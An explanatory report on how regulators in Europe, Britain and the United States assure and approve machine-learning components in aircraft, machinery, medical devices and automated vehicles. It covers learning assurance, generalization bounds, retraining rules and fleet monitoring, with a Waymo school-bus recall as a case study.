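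Developers train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on much more limited aircraft hardware. The converted network may behave slightly differently from the one they tested.

### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) replaces traceability with what it calls "learning assurance". This consists of planned activities that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The learned component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, work on new inputs and tolerate disturbances.

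The W-shaped development process comes from a report that EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean published in March 2020. Its steps form two Vs side by side. The first V runs from the requirements through data and training to verification of the trained model. The second covers adapting the model to the aircraft's computer and testing it there.

A hypothetical network finds the runway in a camera image and shows the pilot whether the aircraft is lined up with it. Its developers first set out the requirements and operating conditions, and describe who will use the system, for which tasks and where. EASA calls the operating conditions for the whole system the operational domain, which the car industry calls the operational design domain. EASA uses "operational design domain" for the more detailed conditions that apply only to the learned component.

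Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, explain that the component's domain must include the range and distribution of each parameter, and that developers must trace these parameters to the system's domain where possible. For the runway finder, a minimum visibility for the aircraft might become a minimum contrast in the image, and the permitted approach angles would determine the runway's possible shapes there.

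These two domains partly replace traceability, and EASA calls them a "proxy" for it, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the agency's latest draft guidance. Engineers cannot trace an output to a rule, but they can check that the network produced it in conditions for which they have evidence. This is a weaker guarantee, since a network can still be wrong in conditions that its developers declared and tested.

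In the next step, data management, the developers check that the data cover the component's domain. If the domain includes landings at dusk on wet runways, the data must include them too. The developers also set requirements for accuracy and correct labels, and keep the training, validation and test data independent. EASA wants them to record the whole path from the raw recordings to each version of the model. If the network classifies a motorway as a runway, an engineer should be able to find which images of motorways it was trained on and how people labelled them.

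Before training, the developers describe the model's architecture and choose how to measure its performance. If they want to show that their training software reliably produces good models, they have to qualify that software, which means proving it trustworthy enough for the purpose. EASA prefers that they rely on the software as little as possible and check the trained model instead. Training ends before the network enters service.

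The developers then verify the trained model on data it has not seen. They must show that it performs well enough, that it generalizes to new inputs, and that small disturbances or adverse conditions, such as glare on the lens, do not cause dangerous errors. Engineers must also understand the model well enough to investigate its mistakes, and pilots need to know when to distrust it. If nobody can fully explain the model, EASA expects additional safety measures.

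Implementation starts the second V. The developers must document every change they make to fit the model onto the aircraft's computer, and show that none of these changes makes the model worse. Even rounding can affect the output. For example, the collision avoidance system ACAS Xu gives the advice with the lowest score. Suppose a trained network scores a left turn at 0.501 and a right turn at 0.502. A computer that stores each score in eight bits can represent only 256 values between 0 and 1, and both scores round to the same value. The software then has to break a tie that did not exist when the developers tested the model.

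The last step is verification on the target hardware. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers have to test the software and hardware together to establish whether the converted model matches the trained one, because checking each piece separately is not enough. If the manufacturer later changes the processor, it has to work out which evidence is still valid.

### A bound on unseen errors

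EASA's objective LM-04 asks for "quantifiable generalization bounds", which are limits on how much worse a model may do on new inputs than on the examples its developers used. The simplest bound uses test data. Let *R*(*h*) be the true error rate of model *h*, let *R*<sup>test</sup> be its error rate on *n* independent test images, and let δ be the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

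$$R(h)\le R^{test}_n(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 images and δ = 5%, the last term is 1.2 percentage points. If the runway finder is wrong on 2% of the test images, its developers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is at most 3.2%.

Learning theory also offers bounds that need only the training data. These have to allow for the fact that training chose the model to fit those very examples. If *m* is the number of training examples and |*H*| is the number of different models that training could have produced, then

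$$R(h)\le R^{emp}_m(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

A network with *W* parameters of *b* bits each has at most 2<sup>bW</sup> possible settings, so ln|*H*| is at most *bW* ln 2. The table compares a tiny network with one the size of SMIRK's detector:

| Network | Data | Error rate may exceed the measured one by |
|---|---|---|
| Any size | 10,000 test images | 1.2 points |
| 1,000 parameters of 8 bits | 1 million training images | 5.3 points |
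| 7.5 million parameters of 32 bits | 1 million training images | 912 points |

No error rate can exceed 100%, so the last bound is useless. Reducing it to one percentage point would take about 830 billion training images. The bound is loose because it has to hold for every parameter setting, including those that memorise the training images and fail on all others. Training usually finds much better settings, but the formula doesn't account for this. Newer bounds account for it and are tighter, but for large networks they are often still too loose to support a safety requirement.

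The bound from test data holds only if the images are independent and come from the same conditions as those in use. If the 10,000 images came from only 100 landings, and all the images from one landing were nearly alike, they would give little more information than 100 independent images. The margin would be about 12 points instead of 1.2. Neither formula accounts for distribution shift.

EASA has therefore supported research on how to produce the evidence it asks for. Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), a two-year project with European Union funding, looked for practical ways to comply with learning assurance. EASA says that Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. They studied how to assess whether a model generalises and is robust, and whether its data are complete and representative.

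MLEAP produced a framework and long reports on methods, but no standard procedure. After the project ended, Werner and colleagues found that EASA still set objectives without specifying the tools or methods for meeting them. They proposed a method for defining the operating domains and tried it on a collision avoidance system similar to ACAS Xu, where it produced a more detailed domain than earlier attempts for the same use.

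### Levels based on the human role

How much evidence EASA asks for depends partly on what people still do. EASA (2026) distinguishes four levels. The examples here are hypothetical.

| Level | Role of the AI and of people | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI processes information in the background, with no direct user and no link to a decision | A program that sorts recorded flight data |
| 1 | The AI helps people perceive, analyse or decide, but they make every decision | The runway finder |
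| 2 | The AI makes some decisions or acts, and people oversee it | A system that taxis the aircraft while the pilot watches |
| 3 | The AI operates with little or no human intervention at the time | A cargo drone without a pilot |

Levels 1 to 3 each have two grades. At level 1A the AI improves what a person perceives, and at 1B it helps the person choose. At level 2A it helps a person reach their own goal, while at 2B the person and the AI share a goal. A person can step in at level 3A but not at 3B.

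EASA's AI levels do not measure how dangerous a system is, so engineers also assign a development assurance level (DAL). A level 1 system can contribute to a crash if it shows the wrong runway and the pilot believes it, and EASA warns that keeping a human "in the loop" is not enough.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first not accept learned components at DAL A or B, the levels for functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. Developers also may not lower a learned component's level merely because it is part of a larger system. This seems to rule out, for now, the arrangement that Fenn and colleagues considered, in which a DAL A monitor allows the learned function to drop to DAL C.

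The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to some of the higher levels. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it argues that people must remain the only decision-makers and that rules should not give AI even limited authority in safety-critical work, which Level 2 already allows. It also considers systems unsuitable if nobody can follow how they reach their outputs, which could exclude most large neural networks. EASA instead asks for an explanation suited to the person who needs it, so a pilot would see the system's limits but not its internal calculations.

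### From guidance to proposed rules

EASA published its first guidance in December 2021, for level 1 only. Issue 02, published in March 2024, extended the guidance to level 2 and developed learning assurance further. It covers machine learning except reinforcement learning. Its worked examples include a visual landing system from Daedalean and an automatic taxiing system from Boeing. The document is not binding, but EASA can apply its objectives to a particular product through special conditions, and has already done so.

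In November 2025, EASA proposed formal rules in NPA 2025-07. The rules respond to the EU AI Act and set general requirements for all areas of aviation. Developers would have to assess risks before seeking approval, define the operating domain, show that their data represent it, and monitor the system in service. Safety-related systems could not learn while operating, so developers would have to retrain them offline and introduce the new version through a controlled process.

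*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the comment period ended in March and that EASA's responses were still pending in September. A second proposal is to apply the general requirements to particular areas, such as aircraft and airports. Until then, manufacturers can see what EASA will probably require but do not have a complete set of rules to follow.

EASA (2026) published Proposed Issue 03 of its guidance in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It adds three topics:

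- Reinforcement learning. Developers have to justify the simulated situations in which the model trains as well as any recorded data.
- Symbolic AI, such as expert systems. People can read the rules, but may not foresee every conclusion.
- Level 3, or advanced automation, where the user may be far away or absent. A person could supervise remotely and respond to alerts, or a separate system could take over the supervision.

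The blog post on the draft also describes a change that EASA calls net safety benefit. Certification has traditionally considered what happens when a system fails and given it no credit for accidents it might prevent. The proposal would allow the required assurance level to drop by one for a system that demonstrably makes flying safer. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, and the level could not fall below a set minimum.

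The idea resembles positive risk balance for cars and has a similar weakness. The reduction would let developers provide less evidence about a system because of its benefit, but they would also have to prove that benefit. For a rare type of accident, this proof may take more data than the reduction would save.

### ED-324/ARP6983

Manufacturers that sell aircraft worldwide need guidance that more than one regulator accepts. DO-178C meets this need because both EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accept it. The committee behind the gap analysis is writing a similar standard for machine learning, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983.

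The draft also uses the W-shaped process and learning assurance. It groups the trained models and the data processing they need into a unit called a machine learning constituent. Engineers assign requirements to this unit, manage its data, design and train the models, and verify the results. They then implement the unit under the existing software and hardware standards, which stay unchanged.

The first edition covers aircraft, with or without a crew, and air traffic control. It applies only to models that learn from labelled examples before entering service, and to functions no more critical than DAL C. Developers therefore still have to do a hazard analysis first to find out whether they can use the standard. It also leaves out information security and human factors, although the safety of a level 1 system depends on how the pilot responds to it.

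In their 2025 presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". DO-178C instead has engineers correct each software error they find or justify leaving it. Accepting errors within thresholds suits a component that will always make some, but only if the thresholds come from the hazard analysis. For a runway detector, the thresholds would also need to limit consecutive errors, as SMIRK's requirements do.

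The standard's publication date has slipped at least twice. In mid-2025, EUROCAE listed the end of that year as the target. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and by August the committee was aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's web page for the committee, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Worked examples and a study of what reinforcement learning would require are due in mid-2027.

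The delay matters for EASA, which wants a finished standard to support its new rules. The FAA thinks the draft focuses too much on how developers produce a model and too little on evaluating the model that will run on the aircraft.

### The FAA's approach

The FAA is starting with individual products and plans to generalise later. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, recommends using existing methods wherever they work and starting with less critical functions. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which continues to change. The first approvals will be for learned AI. Weitering (2024), in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, notes that the FAA roadmap has no timetable, whereas EASA's projects fully autonomous airliners around 2050.

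According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA expects developers to set requirements for six characteristics of the finished model and show that it meets them:

- how closely its outputs match the expected ones
- how it behaves inside and outside its operating domain
- its expected error on new inputs
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- how much its output changes when the input changes slightly
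- whether the data cover all valid inputs

The two regulators differ less than their strategies suggest, because EASA also requires tests of the finished model and the FAA also asks about data. Neither kind of evidence is enough alone, because a careful process can still produce a bad network, which only testing would reveal, and test results are convincing only if the test data was collected and labelled properly.

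The clearest practical result so far is a neural network from the avionics company Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computing power. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating domain, the training data and process, and the test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, a document that sets out how a particular project can comply.

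Collins and the FAA deliberately chose an easy case. The function is at DAL D because it only advises the pilot, who makes the decision. At that level, DO-178C does not require developers to trace source code or measure how much of it the tests execute, so two of the biggest gaps do not arise. The original algorithm can presumably also supply the right answer for any input, which no algorithm can do for a camera image of a runway. The agreement shows that the FAA can accept evidence about a trained network, but it provides little guidance for perception or more critical functions.

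Vision systems have taken longer to gain approval than their developers hoped. Warwick reported in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* that Daedalean expected PilotEye, a system that detects objects in camera images, to be approved by early 2025. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals of learned systems by the end of 2025. EASA's September 2026 overview mentioned no such approval and said that developers were still exploring AI assistance for aircrew.

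## Regulatory approval and changes after release

Lawmakers, regulators and courts give standards legal weight in different ways, and a manufacturer that retrains an approved model may have to meet those standards again.

### From standard to law

EU product laws set broad essential requirements and leave the technical details to standards. The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard, then cites the finished text in the EU's Official Journal. A product that follows the cited text, called a harmonised standard, has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they find evidence that it does not. Manufacturers can use other solutions, but they then have to show that these meet the requirements.

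In aviation, the regulator decides which methods it accepts, as the FAA did with DO-178C. An applicant with a different method has to persuade the regulator that the method is good enough. The regulator can also agree on a method for a single project, as the FAA did for the Collins altitude network, so a project can use this route before a standard exists.

Courts usually consider standards only after someone has been hurt. The EU's new product liability directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer can avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence.

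That test depends on what was known. Researchers have long documented that detectors can fail in conditions missing from their training data, so a manufacturer whose detector failed in snow could hardly argue that the problem was undiscoverable, even if it had followed every standard. The manufacturer also remains responsible for defects it introduces later through software updates, including retrained models.

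### The EU AI Act

The AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that requires third-party assessment, or is itself such a product. The developer of a high-risk system must manage risks, control data quality, keep logs, allow human oversight and show that the system is accurate and robust. These rules apply directly to medical devices, but to cars and aircraft only through the rules for those sectors.

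The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for AI in products by a year, to 2 August 2028, partly because of a lack of standards. According to the European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

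The first, EN 18286, covers how companies set up a quality management system (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). Digital Policy Alert dates the standard's citation in the Official Journal to 14 October 2026. EN 18286 concerns how a company organises its work, so following it creates no presumption that a particular model is accurate or robust. The standards that could create that presumption are still in preparation.

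The amendment also changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to the recitals, which explain the law, systems meant only for convenience, efficiency or automation do not have a safety function.

Emergency braking qualifies because its purpose is to prevent collisions. Software that plans efficient routes for a warehouse robot has no such safety function, but it could still qualify if its failure would endanger someone, for example by sending the robot into a worker. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the rules by describing a dangerous system as a convenience.

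A manufacturer that has sold at least one unit of a product model before August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The wording is unclear on whether retraining counts as a significant change. If it does, a manufacturer that retrains a weak detector to correct it must meet all the new requirements, which it could avoid by leaving the detector unchanged.

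### Machinery with self-evolving behaviour

The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive. It applies from 20 January 2027, which IBF Solutions lists as a correction from 14 January. In the *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), industry asked for a delay, partly because companies and authorities might interpret the new requirements differently. The Digital Omnibus changed other parts of the Machinery Regulation but not its application date.

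The European Parliament lists six categories of machinery that always require third-party assessment. Two of them involve safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". One covers safety components sold separately, and the other covers machines with these functions built in.

The consequences are clearest for devices that detect people. A conventional light barrier belongs to a less strictly regulated group of products. According to draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), their manufacturers can declare conformity themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. However, the manufacturer of a self-evolving person detector always needs a notified body, an independent organisation that the authorities have approved to assess products. A harmonised standard would make that assessment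 easier but could not replace it.

It is unclear whether an ordinary neural network counts as self-evolving if its parameters stay fixed after training. The regulation's recitals exclude software that cannot learn or evolve and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A fixed network no longer learns, but its behaviour was learned from data rather than programmed. *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, by the testing company Intertek, suggests that a network trained in advance may count if it adapts its behaviour during operation. This interpretation is unofficial and does not specify how much a network's output must vary for its behaviour to count as adaptive.

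The Commission's official guide, which will not be legally binding, may settle the question, but it was still incomplete in November 2026. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the editors had published four draft chapters and had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions. Manufacturers may therefore have to decide whether they need a notified body before they know how the Commission interprets the term.

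For control systems that do count as self-evolving and operate with some autonomy, the manufacturer must ensure that:

- the machine never acts outside its defined task and movement space
- the machine records data on its safety-related decisions, and these data remain available for a year
- people can correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

The first requirement resembles the simplex pattern, since an independent controller could enforce the limits whatever the network does. The regulation also prohibits the machine or its operators from making potentially dangerous changes to settings or rules, even while the machine is learning.

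*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes. Nobody can establish why, because the truck kept no record. The Machinery Regulation partly addresses this if the braking system counts as self-evolving. But it requires manufacturers to keep the data only so that they can demonstrate conformity to a national authority that makes a reasoned request. The driver and the workers' safety representative have no right to see it.

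Ståhl and Romani mainly object that the Digital Omnibus removed machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act's high-risk rules. According to Eurogip, manufacturers should in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, including rules on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until harmonised AI standards for machinery exist, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

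Ståhl and Romani call the period until then a limbo and point out that standards cannot create protections that the law does not provide. But other products in the Act's scope also have to wait until that date, so machinery falls behind them only if the Commission is late. What the Commission will write is less certain than whether it will be on time.

### UN and British rules for automated vehicles

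The United Nations has drafted two closely related sets of rules for automated driving systems. One is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale. The other also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Britain has its own law, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

| | UN draft rules | Britain's Automated Vehicles Act |
|---|---|---|
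| Status | A UN working party approved the drafts in January 2026 and sent them to its parent body for a vote in June | Law since May 2024; the government aims to put it fully into effect in the second half of 2027 |
| Safety level | No unreasonable risk, and at least the safety of a competent and careful human driver | At least the safety of careful and competent human drivers, and safer roads overall |
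| Safety case | Required, along with an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety | Not required by the Act itself, but ministers can set detailed requirements in regulations |
| After approval | Manufacturers monitor their vehicles and report safety problems | The government monitors performance and can suspend or withdraw an authorisation |

A careful and competent driver is a stricter baseline than the average driver, but the crash rate of careful drivers is as hard to measure as that of sober ones. An older UN regulation, on automated lane keeping, models such a driver instead. In one of its models, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to assess a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 km/h, the car travels about 19 metres in that time. If the modelled driver could avoid a collision, the automated system must avoid it too.

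This makes the baseline testable one scenario at a time, but only for modelled scenarios. The baseline is also a poor test of perception if the model assumes that the driver has seen the hazard. For example, a driver who sees a pedestrian in snow but reacts slowly may still do better than a detector that misses her.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles with two goals. Automated vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use should make roads safer overall. The second goal resembles positive risk balance. Robotaxis can meet the first goal but not the second if they mainly replace bus journeys, which are safer.

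### Retraining an approved model

Regulators have to distinguish changes that need a new assessment from those that do not. Retraining can invalidate earlier test results, but repeating the whole approval for every update would be slow, and manufacturers might leave known weaknesses uncorrected.

The Machinery Regulation requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it makes further protection necessary. That protection must be either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable and strong.

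This definition fits physical changes, such as a new blade or a heavier arm, better than it fits a retrained network. Suppose an unplanned update makes a factory truck's detector miss more people in dim light. This increases the risk, but if the manufacturer can remove the increase by restoring the old model, the truck needs no new guard and the update may not count as substantial. An update the manufacturer planned cannot be substantial, though the original risk assessment should have covered it.

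The truck must still meet the essential requirements, and the usual EU procedure for an approved design requires the manufacturer to tell the notified body about changes that may affect conformity. The EU also requires a log of every version of the safety software installed after sale. The log must remain available for five years, so an authority could at least find out which version was running when an accident happened.

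For systems that continue to learn after sale, the AI Act explicitly exempts changes from a new assessment if the developer specified them in advance and included them in the documents for the original assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has developed this idea furthest, under a power that Congress gave it in 2022. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with a medical device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission.

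Suppose a company sells software that examines brain scans and moves those with a suspected bleed to the top of the radiologist's list. Its plan would have three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists what may change. Here the company may retrain the model on scans from more hospitals and extend it to one new type of scanner. The purpose of the software must stay the same.
2. The modification protocol sets out how to make and test each change. It covers the collection of data, the retraining, the tests with their acceptance limits, and the release of the update. For example, three radiologists might label each test scan, and the company might keep the test scans from the developers.
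3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together. A model that finds more bleeds may also flag more healthy scans, which could delay urgent cases.

The company retrains the model and tests it on 1,000 scans, 300 of which show a bleed:

| Measure | Acceptance limit | Retrained model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeds found, all scanners | At least 93% | 288 of 300 (96%) | Pass |
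| Healthy scans flagged | At most 10% | 63 of 700 (9%) | Pass |
| Bleeds found, new scanner | At least 90% | 34 of 40 (85%) | Fail |

The model has improved overall, but the plan does not allow the company to release it for the new scanner. The company could release it for the existing scanners only if the protocol allows that. Otherwise, the company has to retrain the model again and repeat the tests.

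Repeated attempts are risky if the test is small. A model that really finds only 88% of bleeds on the new scanner has a 47% chance of finding at least 36 of 40, which is enough to pass. With two independent attempts, the chance that at least one such model passes is about 72%. The company could reduce this risk by using more scans, or by applying the limit to the lower end of a confidence interval instead of the measured rate. It also needs fresh test scans for each attempt.

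If the company wanted its software to detect blocked arteries as well, or to make a diagnosis without a radiologist, the change would fall outside the plan and need a new submission. The company would generally also need one to change the plan itself, for example by lowering the limit for the new scanner to 85%. For other changes outside the plan, the FDA's ordinary rules require a new submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

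A plan of this kind suits a device with a narrow task and clear right answers. It would be harder to write for an end-to-end driving system, because the acceptance limits would have to cover everything the car does. An update that improved driving at junctions might make it worse near fire engines, and testers following the protocol would find this only if it included a test with fire engines.

### Monitoring a fleet

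After release, manufacturers have to check whether the claims in their safety cases remain true on the road. UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators, each of which is a measurement with a limit that corresponds to one of these claims. If the measurement exceeds the limit, the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt. For instance, a safety case might include the claim that a car brakes hard without a reason at most once in 10,000 miles. If the fleet does so once in 2,000 miles, the developers have to correct either the car or the argument.

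Authorities mostly learn about problems from incident reports. In the United States, companies must report serious crashes of automated vehicles, such as those in which someone dies or goes to hospital, within five days. The AI Act will generally give developers up to 15 days to report a serious incident, or ten if someone has died. Neither rule requires companies to report every near miss.

How an authority responds to a safety problem after release depends on its powers. US manufacturers must recall vehicles with a safety defect, and the federal regulator, NHTSA, can order a recall if they refuse. A software recall is usually an over-the-air update, so the cars may stay in service. State authorities can go further. California suspended the permits of a company whose robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian, on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and the company had withheld information.

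In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 robotaxis because they could drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October, after a video from Atlanta showed a robotaxi driving around a school bus whose red lights were flashing. In Austin, cameras on the school district's buses recorded Waymo's cars passing illegally 19 times between the start of the school year and 20 November. In one case, a child who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

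Crash reporting could not have caught the illegal passes of stopped school buses, because the cars hit nobody. Waymo's record of injury crashes in Austin was much better than that of human drivers, and another 19 such passes without a collision would not have changed it. An indicator that counted these passes, with a limit of zero, would have shown a problem after the first one.

Waymo's first correction was also inadequate. According to the school district, five of the 19 cases happened in November, after Waymo reported updating its software. Waymo had already installed the update named in the recall when it filed, but the district recorded further violations afterwards. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, opened an investigation in January 2026.

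To be 95% confident that cars pass fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000 after such a correction, a company needs about 3,000 encounters without a violation, including some in the situations where the old software failed. The company also has to detect every violation. If a car does not recognise that a bus's stop signal is active, it may log the violation as ordinary overtaking. The cameras on the buses could still record it.
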